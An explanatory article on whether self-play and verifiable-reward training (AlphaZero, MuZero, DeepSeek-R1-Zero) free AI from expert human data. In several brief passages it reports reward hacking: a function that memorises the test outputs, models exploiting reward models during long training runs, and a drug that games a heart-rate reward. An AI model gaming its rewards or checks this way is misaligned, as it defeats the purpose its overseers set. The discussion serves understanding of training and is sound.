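# Whether self-play and verifiable-reward training remove dependence on expert human data

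## Where human expertise enters AI training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do from things people made. They train on books and web pages, sample answers that developers pay people to write, and the choices people make when asked which of two answers is better. In medicine, law or advanced mathematics, writing and judging answers well takes experts, whose time is scarce. Two training methods seem to offer a way around this shortage. In self-play, a system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them, as when a chess program plays both sides of millions of games. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and it learns from the attempts that pass.

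Researchers disagree about how far self-play and verifiable-reward training free AI from human experts. If AI still needs experts, a shortage of them would also hold AI back. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes one way this could happen, in which AI takes over entry-level tasks, fewer juniors gain deep experience, and fewer people can evaluate difficult work. If AI can improve without experts, it could surpass people while they are losing the skill to check it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy at several centres, where the detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after AI assistance was introduced. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort may explain some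 of the drop. Gan and Gan's mathematical model gives a reason to expect further loss of skill, because the better an automated checker works, the less additional human skill contributes while it is running, and so an organization lets that skill decline. In their numerical illustration, the organization with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors in normal operation but 21.5 percent when the checker first fails, while the one with the crudest checker catches 86.8 percent and 75.0 percent.

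### From raw text to a working assistant

Developers begin with pretraining. They feed a model an enormous quantity of text and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word the author wrote next. After "Fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light suggest", a model that has processed enough medical writing will put much of its probability on "meningitis". It learned this from text that many doctors had written, without the developer employing any doctors to teach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the text for that model at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The text includes public web pages, material from partner organizations, and synthetic data, meaning text that software generated.

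Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to the later stages of training, says such a model has a great deal of knowledge but can do almost nothing with it on command. If asked about a rash, it may continue with a second person's complaint about the same rash, because a health forum page would continue that way.

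So developers next show the model requests paired with good responses and train it to reproduce the responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. A response that records an expert doing the job is called an expert trace. Traces are much older than chatbots. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier researchers who tuned a program for shogi, or Japanese chess, until it selected the moves that human experts had selected; each recorded game was a trace. One model can also supply demonstrations for another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, calls this distillation and notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The human contribution then lies in whatever made the first model good.

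The remaining stages use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For example, a robot might try many gaits and repeat the ones that carried it farthest. A number called the reward measures how well the system did. In chess, it can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Most chatbot requests have no single correct answer against which to score a reply. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. Scoring the reply means judging whether it is clear, accurate, complete and helpful. Developers therefore base the score on human judgments, in a process described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). They first collect human rankings of alternative answers, then train a second network, the reward model, on thousands of these comparisons until it can predict which answer a person would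 prefer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A cheaper variant skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it still needs a source of comparisons.

RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure that decides without human judgment whether an output is right. Lambert's simplest example asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the model's response and compare it with 77. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. His other example asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). Nobody reads the code; the verifier runs the function on three inputs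 and checks for the outputs 0, 1 and 55.

That second verifier also shows how reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose, can arise. A program that stored the three outputs 0, 1 and 55 and returned nonsense for every other input would collect the full reward. More test inputs would catch it, but somebody has to think of them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists incomplete evaluation rules among the persistent hazards of test-based rewards.

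Not every model goes through all these stages. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work with checkable outcomes, but Lambert writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF. The two are probably describing different products, since a public chatbot needs good manners, unlike a model that only has to pass tests. The developers' own documents are consistent with this explanation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data. Anthropic says in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it uses workers from outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behavior).

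The order of the stages also matters, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already produces occasionally. If every attempt at a problem fails, all of them earn zero reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Its initial attempts depend on the human text and demonstrations it was trained on earlier.

### Six kinds of human input

Yang and colleagues write the aim of reinforcement learning as a short formula, and it is a convenient place to look for the people. Training searches for the weights that make the average of R(q, a) as large as possible. Here q is a task from some collection, a is the model's attempt at it, and R is the rule that turns the attempt into a number. Somebody has to supply the collection of tasks, and somebody has to supply R. The model that makes the attempts brings along whatever it absorbed in the earlier stages. And the formula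 has no term for whether a high R is what anybody wanted. Taking these apart gives six things that the phrase "expert data" tends to run together:

1. The text a base model learns from. It includes textbooks, published proofs and case reports, whose authors mostly had no thought of training a machine.
2. Expert traces, such as a mathematician's worked solution or a programmer's fix for a bug, which a model learns to imitate.
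3. Experts' ratings of outputs, as when a doctor reads two replies to a patient and marks the safer one.
4. The tasks and their reference answers. Someone posed the problem about primes, and someone established that the answer is 77.
5. The design of the reward or verifier. A programmer chooses the inputs on which to test a function; a physician decides that good advice about chest pain must mention emergency care.
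6. The final check on whether the result is what people wanted. To learn how much Mythos 5 could help with developing new chemical weapons, Anthropic had seven PhD chemists work with the model and three with only the internet, and outside specialists graded what they produced.

A rating and a final check can look identical to the doctor doing them, but only the rating feeds back into training. The model therefore adapts to the rating, including to the rater's blind spots. The final check tests whether the training worked, and it is the only one of the six that can expose a reward that was wrong from the start.

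Training that is scored automatically can still depend on experts, and missing this is the most common confusion. Yang and colleagues point out that a computer can calculate the reward even when an expert wrote the reference answer, and that each new task then needs a new answer. In a hard field, writing these answers is expensive, and the expense grows with the size of the training run. Fixed rules, such as those of a game, need much less human work because people write them once and can use them to score any number of attempts. Test suites need an amount of work somewhere between the two. Lambert recalls that the work which coined the term RLVR was going to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name did not quite fit, because a checking function can accept many different correct programs, even for problems whose exact solution nobody knows in advance. Someone still has to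 write the tests, but that person need not be able to write the program.

Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels, according to what people must keep supplying while the model learns. At the lowest level, people supply an answer or judgment for every training example. At the second, human criteria are built into a reusable grader. At the third, rewards come from other sources, such as the outcome of running a program. At the fourth, the system generates or finds its own tasks and environments. The highest level is an idealized loop in which people provide only goals, safety limits and independent oversight. The classification deliberately leaves out how much human knowledge went into the system beforehand. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a language model could reach the highest level even if most of its knowledge came from trillions of words of human writing.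 An assessment of whether AI depends on experts has to count that writing too, so it comes first in the list above.

### A chess program and a medical adviser

AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, started from random play and learned chess by self-play. It used none of the first three kinds of input: human text, human games or human ratings. The rest were present in a limited form. Silver and colleagues list what they supplied: the complete rules, which the program used to simulate moves, recognize the end of a game and score it; a network layout that matched the grid of the board; the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration; and a maximum length, after which a game counted as a draw. A competent amateur could have provided the chess knowledge in that list. There were no reference answers because the rules determine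 who has won. The final check was a match against Stockfish, a champion program that evaluated positions using handcrafted features. This check was easy to trust because AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, which was also what people wanted it to do.

Medical advice has no such rules. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 sample responses and whose comments are turned into written grading criteria. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, these advisers work with the company on both training and evaluation, and they write the realistic scenarios used to test the model. Practicing doctors therefore contribute to ratings, tasks and reward design. The base model has also been trained on a large amount of medical literature.

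Even in medicine, expert-written example answers have lost much of their value as training data. OpenAI asked physicians to reply to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these replies with those from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all, and rated the replies of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians' own. By the panel's standards, training that model to imitate an ordinary physician's written reply would now tend to make it worse. The medical adviser could therefore drop expert examples, as AlphaZero did, but it would still need doctors for almost everything else, including the final check, where medicine compares least favorably with chess. The panel judged qualities of the written replies such as accuracy, completeness and communication, but did not measure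 whether patients who followed the advice got better.

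## The case that experience can replace human data

Some researchers expect that in medicine and most other fields, as in chess, a system that learns from the results of its own actions will eventually need few or no human examples. The best-known advocates are David Silver, first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Their main evidence is a series of game programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019, removing more of the human input over time.

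### Learning Go without human games

Chess programs had long relied on features that grandmasters helped to write down. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, says that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for the board game Go, and programs had to learn from data instead.

DeepMind's AlphaGo began by training on thousands of human amateur and professional games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). One network learned to predict strong players' moves and then improved through self-play, while a second learned to predict the winner. AlphaGo defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

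AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe starting it from random weights, so that it first played random moves, and giving it only the stones on the board as input. Its single neural network, with weights θ, takes a position and returns p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that predicts whether the player to move will win.

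Each round of training begins with a search. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which tries a line of moves and replies from the current position. At each step, the simulation picks the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus roughly proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network first gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move to which the network gave a high probability is therefore tried early, but the search keeps returning to it only if it leads to good positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the evaluation to update Q for every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program calculates the share of simulations that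 went to each move. These shares, written π, are usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities, p, because they take into account positions several moves ahead.

The program picks its move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. The result, z, is 1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side. The program stores every position with its π and its z, and then adjusts the network's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

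l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the error in predicting the result. If the network put v at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.8² = 0.64; if the player lost, it is 1.2² = 1.44.
- −π · log p measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. Suppose the network gave three moves 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the search settled on 10, 70 and 20 percent. The term comes to 1.23, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. Training thus teaches the network to propose at once what the search had to work out.
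- c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a small constant, here 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorizing particular games.

The improved network guides the next round of searches, which find better moves for the network to learn from. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 trial games against the current best network.

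Learning from experts can use almost the same formula. To compare the two methods, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of identical design on records of human games. They set π to 1 for the move the person had played and took z from the result of the game. In self-play, the search produces π and the rules determine z, so neither target requires human data. These targets also improve as the program does, while those from a collection of human games remain limited by the skill of the players.

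### What the human games were worth

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves. It gave the highest probability to the move the professional had played in 54.3 percent of positions, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-taught network after three days of training and 51.3 percent for a larger one after 40 days. Yet the self-taught player, which improved more slowly at first, was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours and ended up stronger. The human games used for training were played by amateurs, so games by stronger players might have narrowed the gap, but Silver and colleagues had shown that a program can agree with experts less often and play better.

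AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win, after three days of training, over the version that had defeated Lee Sedol is weaker evidence on this point, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about another 600. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) Much of the 100–0 result could therefore have come from the better network. AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because both had the same network design and learning method, but Master started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11.

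During training, the program rediscovered much of what people already knew about Go. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred a variation they had not known. It was slow to master the "ladder", a capturing sequence that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

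AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi with almost no changes. It dropped the tricks that depended on the symmetry of a Go board, along with the 55 percent test. The table combines results from both papers. Each match lasted 100 games.

| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins |
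| AlphaGo Zero (larger network), Go | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so it won because it was better at choosing which positions to examine. Silver and colleagues also checked the 12 openings most popular among human players and found that AlphaZero had discovered each one on its own. Training was short in large part because of the hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate 44 million chess games in nine hours, or more than 1,300 a second.

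Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who said AlphaGo Zero suggested that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. The results support his view for these three games, although the programs still needed the complete rules.

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed part of that need too. Their program, MuZero, learned a substitute for the rules that AlphaZero used throughout its search. One network turns the board into an internal state, a second predicts the next internal state and any points scored after a given move, and a third predicts good moves and the likely winner from any internal state. Training only requires these predictions to be accurate over five moves at a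 time, so the internal state does not have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score of 2,041 percent on a scale where human testers score 100.

Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero had no knowledge of the rules, but they explain in an appendix that the program still received the legal moves in its current position and the result of the real game. People had to provide a working game, but not a description of the rules for the program to consult while planning. That makes the method look more useful outside games, since nobody has rules that predict how a patient will respond to a drug, but a doctor can give the drug and find out. However, while longer searches kept improving MuZero's play in Go, the benefit stopped at around 100 simulations on the Atari games,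 which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate learned model.

### Silver and Sutton's four premises

The main difficulty in extending reinforcement learning from board games to the rest of the world is that work such as treating patients or running laboratory experiments has no built-in score. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. By their account, developers turned to human text because it covered so many tasks, but gave up a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Silver and Sutton think AI can now have both that breadth and the ability to discover, and their case has four premises.

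1. Useful human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, they argue, developers have already used most of the material that could improve a strong system, or soon will. New theorems and discoveries are missing from that material anyway. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure would not help for long, because the learner would outgrow it, whereas a self-play opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. The essay offers no measurements of how much good data remains, so the claim of a shortage is a forecast. The point about missing discoveries is stronger, although a model might still reach new results by combining old ones.

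2. Human raters cap performance. When an expert scores a proposed treatment before anyone has tried it, the system earns nothing for an idea that the expert fails to appreciate, and training steers it away from such ideas. The corner variation that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer is the sort of thing a professional might have marked down. Silver and Sutton also argue from history. A system trained on expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics, and people moved past each of these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world. How low the cap sits is less clear. In one passage, Silver and Sutton put it at strategies the rater underappreciates; in another, at existing human knowledge, which is a much stronger claim and does not follow. People can often recognize an answer better than any they could write,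 as the physicians did who preferred a model's replies to those of other physicians.

3. The world is full of grounded rewards, meaning rewards measured from the consequences of an action instead of from an expert's opinion of it beforehand. Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, among them cost, error rates, crop yields, exam results, sales and energy use. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity; a program looking for stronger materials could learn from measured tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good is reporting a consequence, while a baker who approves the recipe is only predicting one.

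4. A little human feedback can steer a large amount of autonomous learning. No single signal captures what a person wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. A user asks to get fitter, and the network combines heart rate, sleep and step count into one number for the system to maximize. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network weighs the signals.

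The essay's cake example removes the expert but still relies on a person to experience the result, and that person needs no special knowledge. Silver and Sutton say that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of that experience is of people. But some of the signals they list depend on expert work. For example, an exam is a useful reward for a Spanish tutor only because someone who knows Spanish wrote it.

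Grounded signals can also mislead. A drug that slows the heart would improve an assistant's score on resting heart rate without making anybody fitter. This is reward hacking, and the human feedback in the fourth premise is meant to catch it. The premise is therefore also a concession, because people still choose the goal and judge whether the system has met it. Even AlphaProof, the essay's theorem-proving example, started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million of its own. Silver and Sutton predict that experience will dwarf human data, which is compatible with still needing some.

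The feedback has to come from somebody who can tell whether things went well. A person can judge a cake in a minute, but it could take decades to learn whether advice on preventing heart disease worked. A user who reports satisfaction with that advice next week will be judging how it sounded, much as an expert rater would, but with less knowledge. Silver and Sutton do not say how their reward function would distinguish this kind of satisfaction from satisfaction with the outcome.

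Time limits the proposal in another way too. AlphaZero could play its millions of chess games in an afternoon because a simulated game takes very little time. A new drug still needs real trials, which can't be rushed. Silver and Sutton see this as a possible safety benefit because it would slow AI that improves itself, but it would slow useful learning just as much. They partly address the delay by having the system learn a world model, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to, such as how a person's sleep would change after joining a gym. The system could then try out plans in the model before acting, as MuZero did with its moves. The Atari results are a reason for caution, because a person's health is harder to predict than Ms. Pac-Man, and planning is only as good as the model's predictions.

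They acknowledge other risks. A system that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They argue that a reward that adapts to signs of human concern could correct some mistakes along the way, but say this is not guaranteed.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men started companies in 2026 to pursue the idea. Silver left DeepMind in January for Ineffable Intelligence, based in London. Fortune (2026) reported that colleagues often regarded him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents because he argued that no other method could take AI beyond human knowledge. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in European history, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from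 Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six new "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that could beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Ineffable had chosen Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for computing power.

The company's plan, at least as its investors present it, is stricter than the essay. Writing for Sequoia Capital, an investor, Huang and Lin promise "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Index Ventures, another investor, likewise describes in *The Superlearner* a system that discovers all knowledge from its own experience without relying on human data. Both firms profit if others believe this, so their pages are a good guide to what the company hopes to do but poor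 evidence that it will work. The plan includes having the system rediscover language, science and mathematics. Language is an odd goal because, although a group of programs might well invent a way to communicate, nothing in their experience would lead them to English. People would have to teach them English or learn the programs' language.

Sutton's company, Oak Lab, instead aims to build a system that keeps learning while it is in use, on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the startup of the game programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, notes that Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for helping to found modern reinforcement learning. He now calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".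 Today's language models mostly stop changing once training ends, and training them further on new material can make them lose what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton considers curable.

He and Javed also reject synthetic data, which they call "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any learning system or simulator. Whatever a system has learned is therefore an approximation that it must keep revising. The objection doesn't apply to board games, where the simulator and the game are the same thing, but a simulated hospital leaves out most of what happens in a real one. The objection may also apply to Ineffable, whose investors speak of a learner in "a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, its builders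 decide what there is to discover, so the learner still depends on their knowledge.

Neither startup has yet produced evidence like AlphaGo Zero's. Reports on Ineffable from January to September 2026 dealt mainly with money, staff and hardware. When Kahn asked about the new hires, the company confirmed them but declined to say more. Oak Lab launched by stating a problem and a goal. The case for experience outside games therefore still rests largely on the essay's arguments, and many researchers are pursuing a different approach. The Decoder noted in its report on Silver's departure that some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models can progress a long way.

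## The case that checkable answers are enough for a pretrained model

A more moderate position than Silver and Sutton's is to keep the pretrained language model and drop only the expert traces it is usually trained on next. On this view, human text gets a model to solve some hard problems some of the time. A verifier can then pick out the successes, and training can make them more common. Lambert recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabeled data was the bulk, learning from labeled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. In LeCun's terms, the moderate position is that a model with enough reinforcement learning needs very little learning from labeled examples, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers.

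The main evidence is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained from a base model without any worked solutions to imitate after pretraining. Guo and colleagues suspected that human solutions might hold a model back. People often leave out where they checked a step or reconsidered their approach, so a model that copies their solutions gets little practice at either. They concluded that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation.

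### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), starts by having the model answer the same question several times. The answers differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random. The verifier scores every answer, and the training program works out how each score compares with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

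Here r is the reward for one answer, A is that answer's advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

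If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which describes experiments with groups of eight, calls this a "gradient stall". In some of those experiments, the training program drew new answers whenever all the scores in a group were equal.

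How often every answer in a group is wrong depends on the model's initial ability. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. At that success rate on a question, about 93 percent of groups of 16 answers would include a correct one, compared with fewer than 2 percent at a success rate of one in 1,000. This fits Lambert's observation that, according to several sources, reinforcement learning for reasoning became practical only with the leading models of about 2024 onward.

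GRPO also limits how much the model changes at each step. It maximizes the average of the following quantity over the group:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD

The ratio ρ is the probability of an answer under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If an update makes a correct answer 1.1 times as likely, the answer contributes 1.1 × 1.73, or about 1.90. The clip function caps ρ at 1 + ε for a good answer, so making the answer even more likely does not increase its contribution. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. A large β would keep the model close to what it learned from human text. Guo and colleagues set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point.

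PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. This is hard when the model may later revise what it has written, and the second network is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. For the reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues gave it a short instruction to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. They used one reward for correct answers and another for using the markers. They did not use a reward model for reasoning, because they had seen language models learn to exploit such models during long training runs. In each of 10,400 steps, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions,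 or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

Its score on the AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. Both final scores were well above the average for human competitors.

Over the same period, R1-Zero's written reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens per problem. It checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches more often, although it received no reward specifically for either. When solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, a partly trained version squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree polynomial. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and report that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's reflections during training. The researchers also helped increase the length by doubling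 the maximum to 65,536 tokens per answer at step 8,200, when both answer length and scores jumped.

Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero's pretraining text also contained much mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of people working through problems. Some of the web pages included answers that OpenAI's models had generated. Guo and colleagues credit this exposure with enabling the base model to produce plausible attempts from which reinforcement learning could select. Researchers disagree about whether this selection creates new abilities or brings out existing ones. The scores show that a model with this background can do without worked solutions in later training. Showing that human solutions would have held it back would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on them.

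The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single solution. The model was also weak at writing and at answering general questions, neither of which its rewards covered.

### What DeepSeek put back to make R1

To make R1, the version intended for general use, DeepSeek returned to the base model and began with supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero generated solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, so they contributed style to solutions that R1-Zero had already found. A language model then rewrote more of the reasoning using their edits as examples, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues say the main reason was to improve the product, since users find reasoning more engaging in the first person. R1-Zero tended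 to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I".

The next stage was reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. A second, larger round of supervised fine-tuning followed, using about 800,000 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1. The examples combined the model's best answers with material unrelated to reasoning, such as writing.

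A final round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, made most of the helpfulness judgments. It compared the two responses in each pair four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because the model began to exploit them with longer training. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek went back to human annotation.

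The table gives scores from Guo and colleagues for R1-Zero, for the base model trained only on the edited solutions, and for the finished R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | After edited solutions only | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
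| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (conversation) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |

R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and holding a conversation. The extra stages added little in competition mathematics and science, where R1-Zero scored higher on two of the three tests. They did improve code editing, and Guo and colleagues attribute part of that gain to software engineering data in the second round of fine-tuning. The moderate position therefore holds less well for code editing than for contest problems.

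The middle column also shows how much a model can gain by imitating good solutions once a machine has found them. Training on a few thousand edited examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 percent. The model was still learning from worked solutions, but the mathematics in them came from R1-Zero.

Sorting DeepSeek's human input into the six kinds makes clear what each model did without.

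| Kind of input | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the base model | Web pages and e-books | The same |
| Expert traces | None after pretraining | R1-Zero's solutions, edited for style; other examples for writing and general tasks |
| Ratings of outputs | None | Preferences, mostly from another model, and safety labels |
| Tasks and reference answers | Exam questions, contest problems, software bugs, puzzles | The same, plus general requests |
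| Design of the reward | Answer matching, software tests, a format rule | The same, plus a language rule and two reward models |
| Final check | Public tests with known answers | The same, plus safety evaluations |

AlphaZero used no human text, and its only task was the game itself. R1-Zero also learned without human reasoning traces or ratings, but DeepSeek needed tens of thousands of tasks to train it. These included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 real software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Software generated some of the logic puzzles, but people had written most of the other material for exams, contests and their own work.

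Past human work also helped build some of the verifiers. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that do not publish their tests, so it had one of its older models write programs to generate new ones. It then filtered these tests using contestants' past submissions, discarding any that rejected a known correct solution and favoring those that caught faults in incorrect ones. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because it had no easy way to check whether a proof was correct.

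### Right answers and sound reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful solution. DeepSeek's science questions had between four and eight options, so a model guessing at random would earn full reward on an eighth to a quarter of its attempts. If experts had to write out good reasoning for the model to copy in order to prevent this, training with verifiable rewards would save much less expert work.

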